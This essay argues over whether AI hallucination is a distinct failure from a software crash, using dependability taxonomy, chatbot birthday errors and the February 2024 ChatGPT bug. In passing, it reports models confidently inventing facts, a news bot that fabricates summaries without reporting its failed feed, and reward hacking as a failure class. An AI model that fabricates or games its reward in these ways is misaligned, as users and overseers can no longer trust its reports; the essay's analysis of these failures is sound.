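# Why AI Hallucination Is a Different Kind of Failure from a Software Crash

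## Crashes, language models and hallucinations: the basic concepts

A software crash happens when a program stops running, usually with a visible sign such as an error message. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An AI hallucination is fluent, coherent output from a language model that presents false or unsupported claims as true. Computer users have dealt with crashes for decades, but they began to encounter hallucinations commonly only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

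Typing `10 * (1/0)` in the programming language Python gives a simple example of a crash. Division by zero has no answer, so the interpreter (the program that runs Python code) abandons the calculation and prints an error message instead of a number. *Errors and Exceptions*, in the official Python tutorial, shows the last line of that message as "ZeroDivisionError: division by zero".

The other example comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source language model, for Adam Kalai's birthday as a day and month, but only if it knew the date. Three attempts produced "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all of which are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Each answer is a real date in the requested format, and nothing in the output marks it as a guess.

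### What a crash is

In Python, an exception is a problem that the interpreter detects while a program is running. A programmer can keep an exception from ending the program by writing a handler, which is code that runs when a particular exception occurs. It might, for instance, ask the user to retype a number. If no handler matches, the exception is "unhandled" and the program stops with an error message. The same division by zero can therefore stop one program while another prints a message and continues, depending on whether the programmer wrote a handler for it.

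Google's Android Developers guide *Crashes* defines a crash as an unexpected exit caused by an unhandled exception or signal. A signal is a notice from the operating system to a running program. The guide's example is SIGSEGV, which a program typically receives after trying to use memory it isn't allowed to access. The operating system detects this error, and the program itself may contain no code that could have detected it.

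When an app crashes on an Android phone, the system ends the app's process and shows the user a dialog saying that the app has stopped. The developer gets a stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress at that moment, along with the type of exception and usually the line of code where it arose. Google also counts crashes, and if at least 1.09% of an app's daily users experience one while actively using it, the app becomes harder to find in Google's store. Google can count crashes across a huge range of apps because the operating system can detect them mechanically, without any information about what each app is for.

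Some crashes are less obliging. A video game may drop the player back to the desktop with no message at all, and part of an app can crash in the background while its owner is doing something else. Still, the program or some part of it has gone. de Souza, Chaim and Kon (2016), in *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization*, a survey of methods for finding bugs, describe crashes as failures that interrupt execution and are therefore apparent. ("Failure" is a technical term here: engineers use it for the wrong behaviour that a user sees, as distinct from the fault in the code and the erroneous internal state in between.)

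### How a language model writes

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text and generates text by choosing among them. Nobody types facts or rules of grammar into it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of general-purpose AI chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that such systems learn from data, whereas ordinary programs follow hand-written instructions. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model, known as weights, to make its mistakes smaller.

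Once training is over, writing is a loop:

1. Software splits the text so far into tokens. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, that the model handles as a unit. OpenAI describes tokens as numbers that stand for "words or sub-word units".
2. The model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next given everything before it. In symbols this is P(next token | tokens so far).
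3. The software chooses one token. It may take the most probable one, or it may sample, which means drawing at random so that likelier tokens come up more often.
4. The chosen token joins the end of the text, and the process goes back to step 2 until the answer is finished.

Steps 2 and 3 are the essential ones, and course slides from Bryn Mawr College (2025) reduce generation to those two. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the model has to continue the words "So long and thanks for". It gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08, so sampling would pick "all" a little under half the time. Once "all" is added, the model computes new probabilities, and "the" becomes the most likely next word. Sampling is also the usual reason the same question can get different answers on different attempts, as the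 birthday question did.

A loop like this can answer a question if the question is written as text for the model to continue. In an example from Stanford teaching material, the text asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and then begins the answer with "A: Charles". The most probable next token is "Darwin", so the software selects it. The answer is right because training has made "Darwin" the likely continuation; the basic loop has no separate step for looking it up in a catalogue of authors. OpenAI's own privacy policy, as captured in March 2026 by ConductAtlas' *ChatGPT Factual Accuracy Disclaimer*, acknowledges that in some cases the words most likely to appear next "may not be the most ...".

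Developers train chatbots in more than one stage. The first, pre-training, exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors. It produces a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. Developers then refine the base model in post-training. They may train it further on selected examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. An assistant is a base model with this further training, so it still writes one token at a time.

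Developers also build products around models. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat interface, web access and connections to other applications. Many current assistants can therefore search for a birthday and copy it from a page. Many also write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before answering. Both features can help a great deal, but assistants that have them can still hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues' mathematical analysis of hallucination covers reasoning models and models with search, as well as models without these features.

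### What counts as a hallucination

Definitions of hallucination vary, but most are similar. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, describe a model stating incorrect "facts" with high confidence. OpenAI warns on a help page that ChatGPT will "occasionally make up facts". The word is only a label and doesn't imply that the model perceives anything. A number of researchers dislike it, and Kalai and colleagues note that the phenomenon differs fundamentally from human hallucination.

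Plenty of bad output falls outside the definition. Kalai and colleagues use "Greatings. How kan eye help?" as an example of an error, but it is a spelling error of a kind that language models mostly avoid. An answer of "I don't know" may be unhelpful, but it asserts nothing false about the subject of the question. Openly hedged statements are harder to classify. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue against scoring "X is likely true" as if it were "X is true". They would judge a hedged statement only if it were specific enough to be wrong, such as a claim that X is 70% likely.

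Hallucinations can be much more elaborate than a wrong date. Kalai and colleagues also asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed at Carnegie Mellon in 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title, from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third, from MIT in 2007. All three titles sound like dissertations in Kalai's field, but all of them were wrong, and so were the years (the dissertation dates from 2001).

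How often models hallucinate depends heavily on the task. The launch announcement for the 2026 safety report, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, lists hallucinations among the failures that have become less common, but progress has been uneven. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models named software packages (bundles of reusable code) that do not exist, using about 40,000 responses from each model. Invented names made up from 3.63% of all package mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. The best model in a 2024 study had a rate of 3.59%, so the best score on this narrow task did not improve in two years. The five models did not include the strongest of late 2026, and the rate for package names is a poor guide to the rate for birthdays.

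### Conflict with the world and conflict with a source

Researchers commonly judge whether a language model's output is false by comparing it with either the text the model was given or the facts about the world. Liu and colleagues begin with a case where the two standards give different results. A user gives a model the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asks where Holmes lives. The model answers that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summarisation might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the supplied text, while one who studies general question answering might not, because it is true.

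Two more of their examples are clearer. In one, a news article reports that TechCorp took in $2.1 billion in a quarter, missing analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion, but the model's summary says TechCorp exceeded expectations. Anyone with the article can see that the summary contradicts it. In the other, a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature without supplying a document. The model answers Haruki Murakami, but Jon Fosse won. This answer conflicts with facts about the world, and nothing in the conversation would reveal the error. The birthday and dissertation answers are also errors of this second kind.

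Either conflict can occur without the other. If the TechCorp article had misprinted the revenue figure, a summary that copied it would be faithful to the article but wrong about the company. A summary that corrected the figure without noting the change would be accurate, but it would no longer match its source.

Liu and colleagues use one definition for both kinds. The evaluator first chooses a reference world, which is whatever counts as true for the task. This is the article in one case and the official prize records in the other. The evaluator also chooses a conflict policy, a rule for which source takes precedence when two disagree. After that, the evaluator breaks the output into individual claims and marks each one true, false or unknown. An output y, given in response to an input x, counts as a hallucination if at least one claim c in y is false, written T(x, c) = false, where T is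 the truth function determined by the chosen world and policy. The Murakami answer accurately described the novelist's themes, but it still counts as a hallucination because it also contained a false claim.

Researchers disagree about whether claims in the "unknown" category are hallucinations. In another example, a model says that Freedonia, the invented country in a Marx Brothers film, has a population of two million. No available document supports or contradicts this, so under the formula the claim alone would not make the answer a hallucination. Research on summarisation has often been stricter, counting any statement that the source document does not support as a hallucination, even if it is true. The wider definition, "false or has no support", covers both cases.

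Researchers also use the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination for roughly the same division, but they define them inconsistently. For Kalai and colleagues, an extrinsic hallucination contradicts the training data or external reality. In an older usage that Liu and colleagues describe, it is a statement that cannot be verified from the source and may well be true. The phrases "conflict with the world" and "conflict with a source" avoid this ambiguity.

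### Coherence and truth

Hallucinated text is coherent, which here means grammatical, on topic and internally consistent. The Murakami sentence is grammatical, answers the user's question and does not contradict itself. A reader can confirm this without knowing anything about the prize.

A text's coherence depends only on the text, but its truth also depends on the world, so a sentence can become false without changing. "Jon Fosse is the most recent winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature" was true at the end of 2023 and became false in October 2024, when Han Kang won. *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV* (2026) draws a comparison with computer systems in which damaged data can still arrive in a valid format. Fluent text likewise works as a signal that the operation succeeded, whether or not the content is right.

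The two properties are related. If a text contradicts itself, at least one of its claims must be false, but a consistent text can still be entirely false. Each of the three birthdays is a coherent answer on its own. Together they conflict, because a person has only one birthday, so a reader can tell that at least two are wrong without knowing when Kalai was born. The reader has to look outside the text to find out that all three are wrong.

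## The argument that hallucination is a separate kind of failure

People who say that a hallucination is a different sort of failure from a crash usually say it in a sentence or two. Written out in full, the reasoning has five premises:

1. A crash is a breakdown of execution.
2. A language model can execute correctly and still produce output that is incompatible with reality.
3. It can do so every time someone asks.
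4. The output is coherent, so nothing in it marks it as wrong.
5. Failures that differ in cause, sign and remedy belong in different classes.

It follows, supposedly, that hallucination belongs in a class of its own.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. A program executes correctly if it carries out its computation as written, without a coding or hardware fault. If that premise holds, DeepSeek-V3 chose each token as its developers intended even when it gave three wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* points out that nothing in the process checks whether the text is true, and Kalai and colleagues trace false answers to ordinary statistical pressures in training.

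The first premise is true at only one level. When `10 * (1/0)` stops a Python program, the program has broken down, but the interpreter running it is working as documented. So a crash can also involve software that runs as intended. Unlike a crash, in which at least one layer fails to finish its work, a hallucination can occur even when every layer finishes.

Repetition matters less than the third premise suggests. That division fails in Python every time too, so repetition can't be what separates hallucinations from crashes. Repetition does make a passing disturbance, such as a stray memory error, an unlikely cause, since it might spoil one answer but would hardly spoil the answer every time the same question is asked. A mistake in the code could, though, and the third premise doesn't rule that out.

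### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The weak conclusion is that a hallucination is not a crash, and the first two premises are nearly enough to establish it. When a model hallucinates, it finishes its answer and the process keeps running, so Google's crash counter for Android apps would not record a crash.

This doesn't settle much, because many ordinary bugs don't cause crashes either. A spreadsheet that adds up the wrong column also finishes the calculation and shows a total.

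The strong version of the argument is that a hallucination is not a software fault of any kind. CASMI, a centre at Northwestern University, comes close to this in *The Hallucination Problem*, which describes hallucinations as "not bugs" but a fundamental part of how the models work, since developers build language models to imitate how people use language, not to serve as encyclopedias. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) likewise calls hallucination a "structural limitation" rather than a "bug", arguing that no model of finite size can correctly approximate every computable function.

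Both arguments rely on the doubtful inference that hallucination is not a bug because nobody can remove it entirely. A pocket calculator can't display one third exactly because the decimal never ends, so 0.3333333 is not a bug, but 0.3400000 would be. Likewise, a proof that every model must make some errors doesn't show that a model had to get a particular person's birthday wrong when it could have answered "I don't know".

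### Execution and output

If correct execution and true output really are independent, all four combinations of them should be possible.

| | Output true | Output false or senseless |
|---|---|---|
| **Execution correct** | A model continues "A: Charles" with "Darwin" when asked who wrote *The Origin of Species* | DeepSeek-V3 gives "03-07" as Adam Kalai's birthday |
| **Execution broken** | A memory error slightly alters the probability of "Darwin", but the software still selects it | A bug makes ChatGPT produce meaningless strings of words in February 2024 |

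The example in the lower left cell is invented but plausible. If "Darwin" is far more probable than any other token, a small arithmetic error won't change which token ranks first.

The lower right cell describes a real incident. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), an optimisation on 20 February 2024 introduced a bug into the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens. The small programs that do the model's arithmetic gave incorrect results on certain configurations of graphics chips, so the model chose slightly wrong numbers and produced word sequences that made no sense. OpenAI found the cause, released a fix and confirmed that the problem had gone.

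No one has reported an incorrect calculation of this sort behind DeepSeek's birthdays, but no one has audited the arithmetic either. A subtler bug than OpenAI's could in principle turn one plausible date into another, and the user would see what looked like an ordinary hallucination. A reader therefore can't tell from the answer alone which row of the table it belongs in. The argument for putting the birthdays in the top row is that training explains them well without any broken part.

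A crash has no obvious place in the table because it usually leaves no answer that could be true or false. The entries in the bottom row most similar to hallucination are bugs that produce wrong output without signaling an error. The strong conclusion is harder to defend when hallucination is compared with these bugs than with crashes.

### Hard cases

If a user asks for a short story in which a chemist wins a Nobel Prize for turning lead into bread, most of its sentences will be false, but none is a hallucination, because the model isn't presenting them as true. The same sentences in a biography of a real chemist would be hallucinations. Under the definition in Ministry of Testing's *Hallucinations*, a glossary entry for software testers, invented content is still a hallucination, but whether it is a defect depends on the system's intended use. Under either definition, an engineer could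 not tell the two cases apart by inspecting the execution alone, and would also have to know what the user wanted.

Outdated facts raise a different difficulty, because a claim that was true when a model was trained can later become false. A model that finished training in early 2024 might still name Jon Fosse as the latest winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), a thesis, lists outdated knowledge among the causes of hallucination, and Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, includes "temporal disorientation" among its forms. A claim can also go from false to true. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), which tests models on impossible programming requests, uses the term "relative" hallucinations for claims that are false now but could become true. An invented software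 package would fit, since somebody could later publish a real one under that name.

So an answer can become a hallucination, or stop being one, without any change to the model. Crashes aren't like this, because later events can't change whether a program stopped. But ordinary software can also become wrong without any change to its code. A payroll program that still applies last year's tax rate gives wrong results, and its users will expect an update.

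*What are AI hallucinations?* (Furze, 2026) notes that a summary can faithfully repeat a falsehood from its source. This case is easier to classify once the task is clear. If the user asked what the document says, the model answered correctly and the error is in the document, but if the user asked what happened, the answer is wrong.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reverse case, in which a true answer counts as a failure. It defines a failure as any output containing at least one claim that a person would not have obtained by consulting a designated body of reliable content. An airline chatbot that invents a refund policy fails this test, but so does a model that ignores the documents it was supposed to use and answers correctly from its training. The second answer would go in the table's "true" column despite being a failure, so the columns are too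 coarse for any task with an assigned source.

Glitch tokens, which set off strange output when they appear in a prompt, are a problem for the fourth premise. When researchers asked text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, what it knew about "TheNitrome", its reply began "Curry is a type of dish". When they added a space to make "The Nitrome", the model described an independent game studio of that name. Since it handled the second version normally, a general software breakdown probably didn't cause the first reply.

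The sentence about curry is grammatical and true, but it has nothing to do with the question, so any reader can see that something is wrong. On the screen, it looks more like the output of OpenAI's 2024 bug than like a wrong birthday. *Refusing the Impossible* might count similar output as hallucination, since it includes "degenerate output", such as placeholders or repeated text, among the forms of hallucination. A definition that requires coherence excludes such output. Under that definition, correct execution can produce bad output that isn't hallucination, so the second premise is broader than the conclusion needs.

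The calculator with a wrong constant is the hardest case. If a programmer types π as 3.15, the calculator finds the area of a circle with a radius of 10 by multiplying 3.15 by 100, and it shows 315 instead of about 314.16. It doesn't crash. It gives the same wrong answer every time, and the answer is a well-formed number with nothing to mark it as wrong. If "correct execution" means only that the processor followed its instructions, everything in the first four premises about a hallucinating model is also true of this calculator. Yet any programmer would call this a bug, so the strong conclusion can't follow from those premises alone.

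A defender can reply that correct execution also requires code without faults, and that 3.15 is a coding fault. Somebody typed the wrong number on a line that anyone can find, and correcting it fixes every circle at once, whereas no programmer typed "03-07" into DeepSeek-V3. This reply seems fair, but it shifts the dispute to whether a model's weights, which are set during training rather than typed by anyone, can be faulty in the way a constant can.

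### Cause, sign and remedy

The rest of the argument depends on the fifth premise. It's a reasonable rule for sorting failures, but hallucinations don't all have the same cause, sign and remedy.

Computer code provides the clearest exceptions to the idea that hallucinations give no visible sign of failure. A model may write a program that calls a function that doesn't exist. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, observes that running the code exposes the invention at once, because it produces an error. The model ran properly when it hallucinated, and the program it had written crashed. Willison treats these hallucinations as a separate issue from bugs and considers them the least harmful kind, since prose can't be tested by running it.

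Researchers who study generated code disagree about what counts as a hallucination. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) calls `pritn("Hello")` a mistake because it misspells "print", but calls a confident use of `calculateSquareRoot()` a hallucination if the relevant library has no such function. *Refusing the Impossible* draws a similar distinction and reserves "error" for buggy code that refers to real things. The thesis on uncertainty estimation uses a much broader definition, which includes any generated code that fails to run or doesn't do what the user specified. Under that definition the misspelled "print" is also a hallucination, which leaves very little support for the idea that hallucinations pass unnoticed.

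The causes of hallucination also vary. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) looks at failures in a working system built around a language-model agent, a model that carries out tasks through other software. In all four documented cases of fabrication, the model behaved exactly as trained, writing fluent text based on bad text the surrounding system had given it. Error logs had ended up in a store of saved data, old alerts had stayed in the chat history, and summaries from other days had arrived with no label showing where they came from.

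A reader describes a similar failure in a comment on a 2026 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The reader has a bot that summarises the news each morning, and it has never given a false summary when the news arrives. When the feed fails, the bot reports no error and most often summarises news it has made up.

In these incidents an ordinary software fault and a hallucination occur together. A conventional program with no news to read might have stopped or shown an empty page. Much of the remedy is also ordinary software work. *When Errors Become Narratives* recommends keeping error messages out of the model's input, removing old alerts and labelling sources, along with explicitly instructing the model not to invent things. If failures are classed by cause and remedy, these hallucinations belong at least partly with software faults, unlike the birthday errors. The hallucination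 itself occurs in the model, but an engineer who had to prevent a recurrence would start with the surrounding software, where the fault is. Four incidents in one system are too few to show how common this is.

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) is a precedent for giving such failures their own class without making the strong claim. It listed eleven kinds of deliberate attack on machine-learning systems and six kinds of unintended failure. It described unintended failures as cases where a system "produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome", which is very close to the second premise. Hallucination wasn't among the six, which included reward hacking, where a system exploits a gap between its stated reward and what its designers wanted, and failures under conditions that testing hadn't covered.

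Their reasons were practical. Software developers and lawyers kept interpreting machine-learning failures as traditional attacks, such as data theft, and the researchers wanted a shared vocabulary that would make the differences clear. But they also linked their list to a "bug bar", which rates the new vulnerabilities alongside traditional software ones so that engineers can process both the same way. They evidently thought these failures could be meaningfully different from ordinary bugs and still be handled alongside them.

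### "What it always does"

Informal versions of the argument distinguish hallucinations from errors in different ways. The Seth's Blog post *Hallucinations are not the same as errors* (2025) does so by scale. It counts a false statement that it rained on a certain day as an error, and a 1,000-word essay with invented rules for Lansquenet, an obsolete card game, as a hallucination. This matches how many people use the word, but it's hard to see how much invention would be enough, since a made-up birthday is only a few characters long.

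Another commenter on Alexander's essay writes that most programs "output meaningless garbage when there's a fault", whereas language models and people produce "very sensible nonsense". OpenAI's 2024 incident fits this claim, because ChatGPT produced garbage when it had a real fault. But faulty programs often give neat, plausible and wrong results, as the miscalibrated calculator and the payroll program did. The commenter was arguing for a different conclusion, that models and human minds may compute in similar ways.

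A commenter in the same discussion rejects the idea that hallucination is a separate kind of failure, and compares a model's wrong answers to a slow leak in a car's brake line. But a leak is a broken part that a mechanic can point to. A closer comparison, also from the discussion, is a car that works properly but goes the wrong way because the driver turned the wheel right instead of left.

In December 2023, Andrej Karpathy, then an AI developer at OpenAI, put the point more radically by calling large language models (LLMs) "dream machines" (reproduced in Willison, 2023). He wrote that a prompt starts the dream, the model's hazy recollection of its training documents shapes it, and the result is useful most of the time. People speak of hallucination only when the dream strays into factual error. This "looks like a bug", Karpathy wrote, but is "just the LLM doing what it always does". Gary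 Marcus's *Humans versus Machines*, which is much more critical of the technology, also attributes true and false statements to a single process.

Karpathy's full statement is more moderate than the strong conclusion, although the remark sounds like that conclusion when taken alone. The Decoder's *Here is an interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy* reports that Karpathy considered hallucination a strength of the underlying model but a possible problem in assistants built on it. Karpathy listed ways to reduce it in assistants, including supplying the model with retrieved documents, checking several answers for inconsistencies and letting the model use tools. The remark therefore supports the second premise for the bare model, but an assistant has a job to do, and Karpathy thought developers should try to make it do that job better.

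Some programmers deny that hallucination is a distinct kind of output. They say the model always operates as designed, and people call its output a "hallucination" when it turns out to be unfit for its purpose. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) takes a similar view, describing the label as a "post-facto subjective judgement" by a human. It argues that nobody can meaningfully separate one piece of generated language from another, because there is no algorithm for truth.

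The story about the chemist supports part of this view, since the same sentences can be acceptable or not depending on what the user asked for. "Post-facto" is also fair, because someone has to check the answer after the model produces it. "Subjective" is too strong, because Kalai's birthday is a matter of record, and two people who look it up will agree that "03-07" is wrong. Such checks are meaningful even though there is no general algorithm for truth.

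If the programmers are right, the weak conclusion holds, because counting hallucinations requires knowing what the answers were supposed to do, whereas Android can count crashes without any information about what an app is for. The strong conclusion is much harder to defend, because the calculator with the wrong value of π also operated exactly as written, and "unfit for its purpose" describes its fault well.

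## Where software engineering would classify a hallucination

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published in 2004 by Avižienis, Laprie and two colleagues, classifies the ways computing systems go wrong. Wrong output without a crash is one of the ordinary ones. The effort dated back to a joint committee in 1980. In the 2004 paper, the four complained about the "unnecessarily confusing introduction of purportedly 'new' concepts" for problems that engineers could already name. People who call hallucination a new kind of failure are open to the same complaint. On the face of it, a hallucination is a standard case, because the output is wrong but arrives on time and without warning.

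### Fault, error and failure

In this vocabulary, a system's function is what people intend it to do, and its service is the behaviour users see. A failure is the event in which the service departs from the function. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of the error.

In the calculator, the fault is the mistyped 3.15. It stays dormant while the user adds up a shopping bill. When the user asks for the area of a circle, the program loads 3.15 into working memory, which is the error. The failure occurs when 315 appears on the screen. Many errors never cause a failure, because the program overwrites the bad value or never uses it. A Python program that crashes on a division by zero follows the same sequence. Its fault might be a missing check for zero, which stays dormant until somebody enters a zero.

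A wrong birthday is clearly a failure if a chatbot's function includes answering questions correctly. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to give a date only if it knew the answer, so the correct service was either the right date or no date. The error is harder to identify, but it could reasonably be the set of probabilities that made a date likelier than a refusal. An investigator might attribute the fault to the weights, the training data, the training objective or the decision to offer the model for factual questions. Any of these could qualify, because a cause that investigators "adjudge" or "hypothesize" doesn't have to be a bad line of code.

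Other definitions of a fault are stricter. De Souza and colleagues use one from a standard of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, in which a fault is an incorrect step, process or data definition in a program. *The landscape of software failure cause models* (Feinbube, Tröger and Polze, 2016) defines a software fault as a minimal set of deviations from correct code that can trigger an error when the program runs. Nobody can say what the correct weights would have been, so the birthdays have no fault in that sense.

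Feinbube and colleagues also reviewed 156 papers that model the causes of software failure. Many discussed only defects in source code, and few modeled bad internal states. This focus on code may be why "there is no bug in the code" sounds like "nothing has gone wrong". The 2004 definitions don't support that inference, but most of the research programmers are likely to come across is about code.

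The meaning of "error" also varies. De Souza and colleagues quote an IEEE definition of an error as the difference between a computed value and the correct one, which makes "03-07" itself an error. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows a later standard that orders the terms differently, with an error (a bad state or a human mistake) producing a fault in the software. Anyone who claims that a hallucination "is not an error" therefore needs to say which definition they are using.

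Some hallucinations may come from a conventional hardware fault. Memory chips occasionally flip a bit, for instance when radiation strikes them, and engineers call the resulting bad value a soft error. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) describes a tool that injects bit-level errors into language models. The damaged models hallucinated in four main patterns, and the researchers compared how these varied with the error rate, the model's architecture, the task and the internal component. Hardware errors can therefore cause hallucinations, but an experiment that injects errors deliberately can't show how often this happens in daily use.

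A standard way to catch such errors is to run the same computation on two identical machines and compare the results, on the assumption that hardware components fail independently. Suppose one copy of DeepSeek-V3 answered "03-07" and another, making the same random choices, answered "15-06". An engineer would suspect the hardware, or at least a difference in how the two machines round numbers. If both copies answered "03-07", the comparison would not show whether the answer was wrong, because both share whatever produced it.

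Avižienis and colleagues describe the same limit for reproducible design faults. Their remedy is design diversity, which means building separate systems for the same job and comparing their outputs. The question about Kalai's dissertation tested this by accident, when three chatbots from different developers gave different titles. Matching answers would not have proved the title correct, since models from different companies may learn the same mistake from similar text.

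### How the two failures compare

Avižienis and colleagues classify failures by what goes wrong with the service, whether the system reports the failure, whether all users see the same thing, and how much harm the failure causes.

In a content failure, the user receives wrong information, and in a timing failure, the information comes too early or too late. If both content and timing are wrong, the service has either halted or become erratic. A crash is normally a halt, while a hallucination is a content failure. DeepSeek, for example, gave birthdays promptly, but the dates were wrong.

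A failure is signalled if a mechanism in the system checks the service, detects the loss and warns the user, as Android does with its dialog about a stopped app. A video game that drops its player back to the desktop without a message has also halted, but without a signal. Hallucinations are usually unsignalled. A standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes isn't such a signal, because it appears beside right and wrong answers alike. The checking mechanism can also raise a false alarm, much as a chatbot does when it attaches a warning to a correct answer.

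Programmers often use "silent failure" for any failure that the system doesn't report, and a hallucination is one in that sense. Avižienis and colleagues use the term only for a system that delivers no service at all, so a fluent false answer doesn't meet their definition.

Consistency applies to systems with two or more users. If a shared server goes down, everyone who depends on it sees the same failure. In an inconsistent failure, users see different things, and some may receive correct service. Hallucinations are often inconsistent because of sampling. If DeepSeek's three answers had gone to three people, each would have received a different birthday. If the software always chose the most probable token, the same prompt would normally give everyone the same wrong date, and the failure would be consistent. Whether a failure recurs on a second attempt is classified separately in the taxonomy,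 as a property of the fault.

| | Crash | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| **What goes wrong** | The service halts | The content is wrong |
| **Whether the system reports it** | Usually | Usually not |
| **Whether users see the same thing** | Usually, if a shared service stops | Often not, because of sampling |
| **How much harm follows** | Anything from minor to catastrophic | Anything from minor to catastrophic |

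By these definitions, a hallucination is an unsignalled content failure, like the calculator's 315. That puts it in a different category from a crash, as the weak conclusion requires. But engineers had already been dealing with unsignalled content failures for decades, so the definitions don't support the strong conclusion.

The category is very broad, however. In February 2024, a bug made ChatGPT produce meaningless strings of words. That was also a content failure, and it was unsignalled unless some mechanism warned users. Anyone could see that the output was nonsense, but the taxonomy classifies failures by whether the system gives a warning, not by whether a person would notice. A defender of the strong conclusion can fairly object that the taxonomy leaves out coherence, the feature that makes hallucinations troublesome. But that is a reason to add a subdivision for coherent errors, which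 would also include the calculator's 315.

Engineers sometimes prefer a crash to a wrong result. They build what Avižienis and colleagues call fail-halt systems, which, to an acceptable extent, fail only by halting, so that whatever depends on them doesn't have to cope with wrong values. The nearest equivalent for a language model is abstention. If a model answered "I don't know" whenever it would otherwise have been wrong, it would still let its users down, but they could see when it had.

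### Two meanings of "reliable"

A company that runs a language model may call it reliable because the servers rarely go down, while its users may call the same model unreliable because it makes things up. Both can be right, since the company is judging execution and the users are judging service.

A model can execute reliably and still often give wrong answers. Suppose it receives 10,000 questions and finishes 9,999 answers, of which 2,000 contain a falsehood. Its execution is 99.99% reliable, but its service is correct only about 80% of the time. Conversely, a program that crashes every afternoon has poor execution even if it never gives a wrong answer.

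Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as "continuity of correct service", so the users are using the word more accurately. They define availability, which people often equate with a server being up, as readiness for correct service. By these definitions, a model that answers every question promptly but wrongly is neither reliable nor available, even if its uptime is high.

The ambiguity arises because a chatbot consists of layers with different functions. The chip must carry out instructions, the software that runs the model must compute probabilities and choose tokens accordingly, and the assistant must answer questions. When DeepSeek-V3 gives a wrong birthday, the two lower layers may have delivered correct service while the top one failed. "The model worked as intended" is then true of the lower layers, but it doesn't mean the assistant worked.

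Failures can also spread between systems, because a failure in one system is a fault for any system that depends on it. For example, if a model invents a software package, an installation program that looks for the package may halt with an error message. The hallucination is a failure of the model and a fault for the installer. Using the same vocabulary for both systems lets an engineer trace the whole sequence, and a separate scheme for hallucinations would lose that benefit.

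A dependable system can still fail. Avižienis and colleagues define dependability both as the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust and as the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. By the second definition, a model that occasionally hallucinates could be dependable for suggesting film titles but not for checking drug doses.

### When the specification is at fault

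Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against a system's function, not the written description of that function. A program that works as designed can therefore still fail, even if it complies fully with its specification, because the specification may omit something or get something wrong. They call such an omission or error a specification fault. If the specification for a payroll program names last year's tax rate, the programmers may implement it perfectly, and the staff will still get the wrong pay.

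As a result, the four authors accept that failures can be "subjective and disputable" and that identifying one may take judgment. The programmers who call "hallucination" a label for unfit output are right that it can involve judgment, but so can identifying a failure in a payroll program.

Engineers check for the two kinds of trouble separately. Verification tests whether a system meets its specification, and validation tests the specification itself. Engineers often summarize verification as "Did we build the thing right?" and validation as "Did we build the right thing?"

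Engineers can verify that a language model's software multiplies numbers correctly, and that a token with a probability of 0.44 comes up in about 44% of samples. A model can pass both tests and still hallucinate. Validation checks whether the specification itself suits the system's use. "Continue this text in a likely way" is plainly an inadequate specification for something that people consult about birthdays. On this reading, a hallucination results when a system satisfies the wrong specification.

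That account is a little too simple, because developers also train assistants to do more than produce likely text, and some of this training aims at accuracy. The specification "state only what is true" would describe the function better, but developers still wouldn't know how to build such a model or how to decide whether a given answer complies. Testers call the second difficulty the oracle problem. A hallucinating assistant may therefore have an adequate statement of purpose and fail to meet it.

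Avižienis and colleagues describe another class that fits some hallucinations well, the deliberate but non-malicious development fault. It comes from a deliberate decision, usually a trade-off between good behaviour and cost, speed or ease of use. Developers often recognise the decision as a fault only after the system has behaved unacceptably. If a company lets its chatbot guess because customers dislike refusals, the software does what the company wanted and nobody has made a typing error, but the decision may still be the fault behind a wrong birthday. Who is responsible for that decision is partly a legal question.

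### The Pentium division flaw

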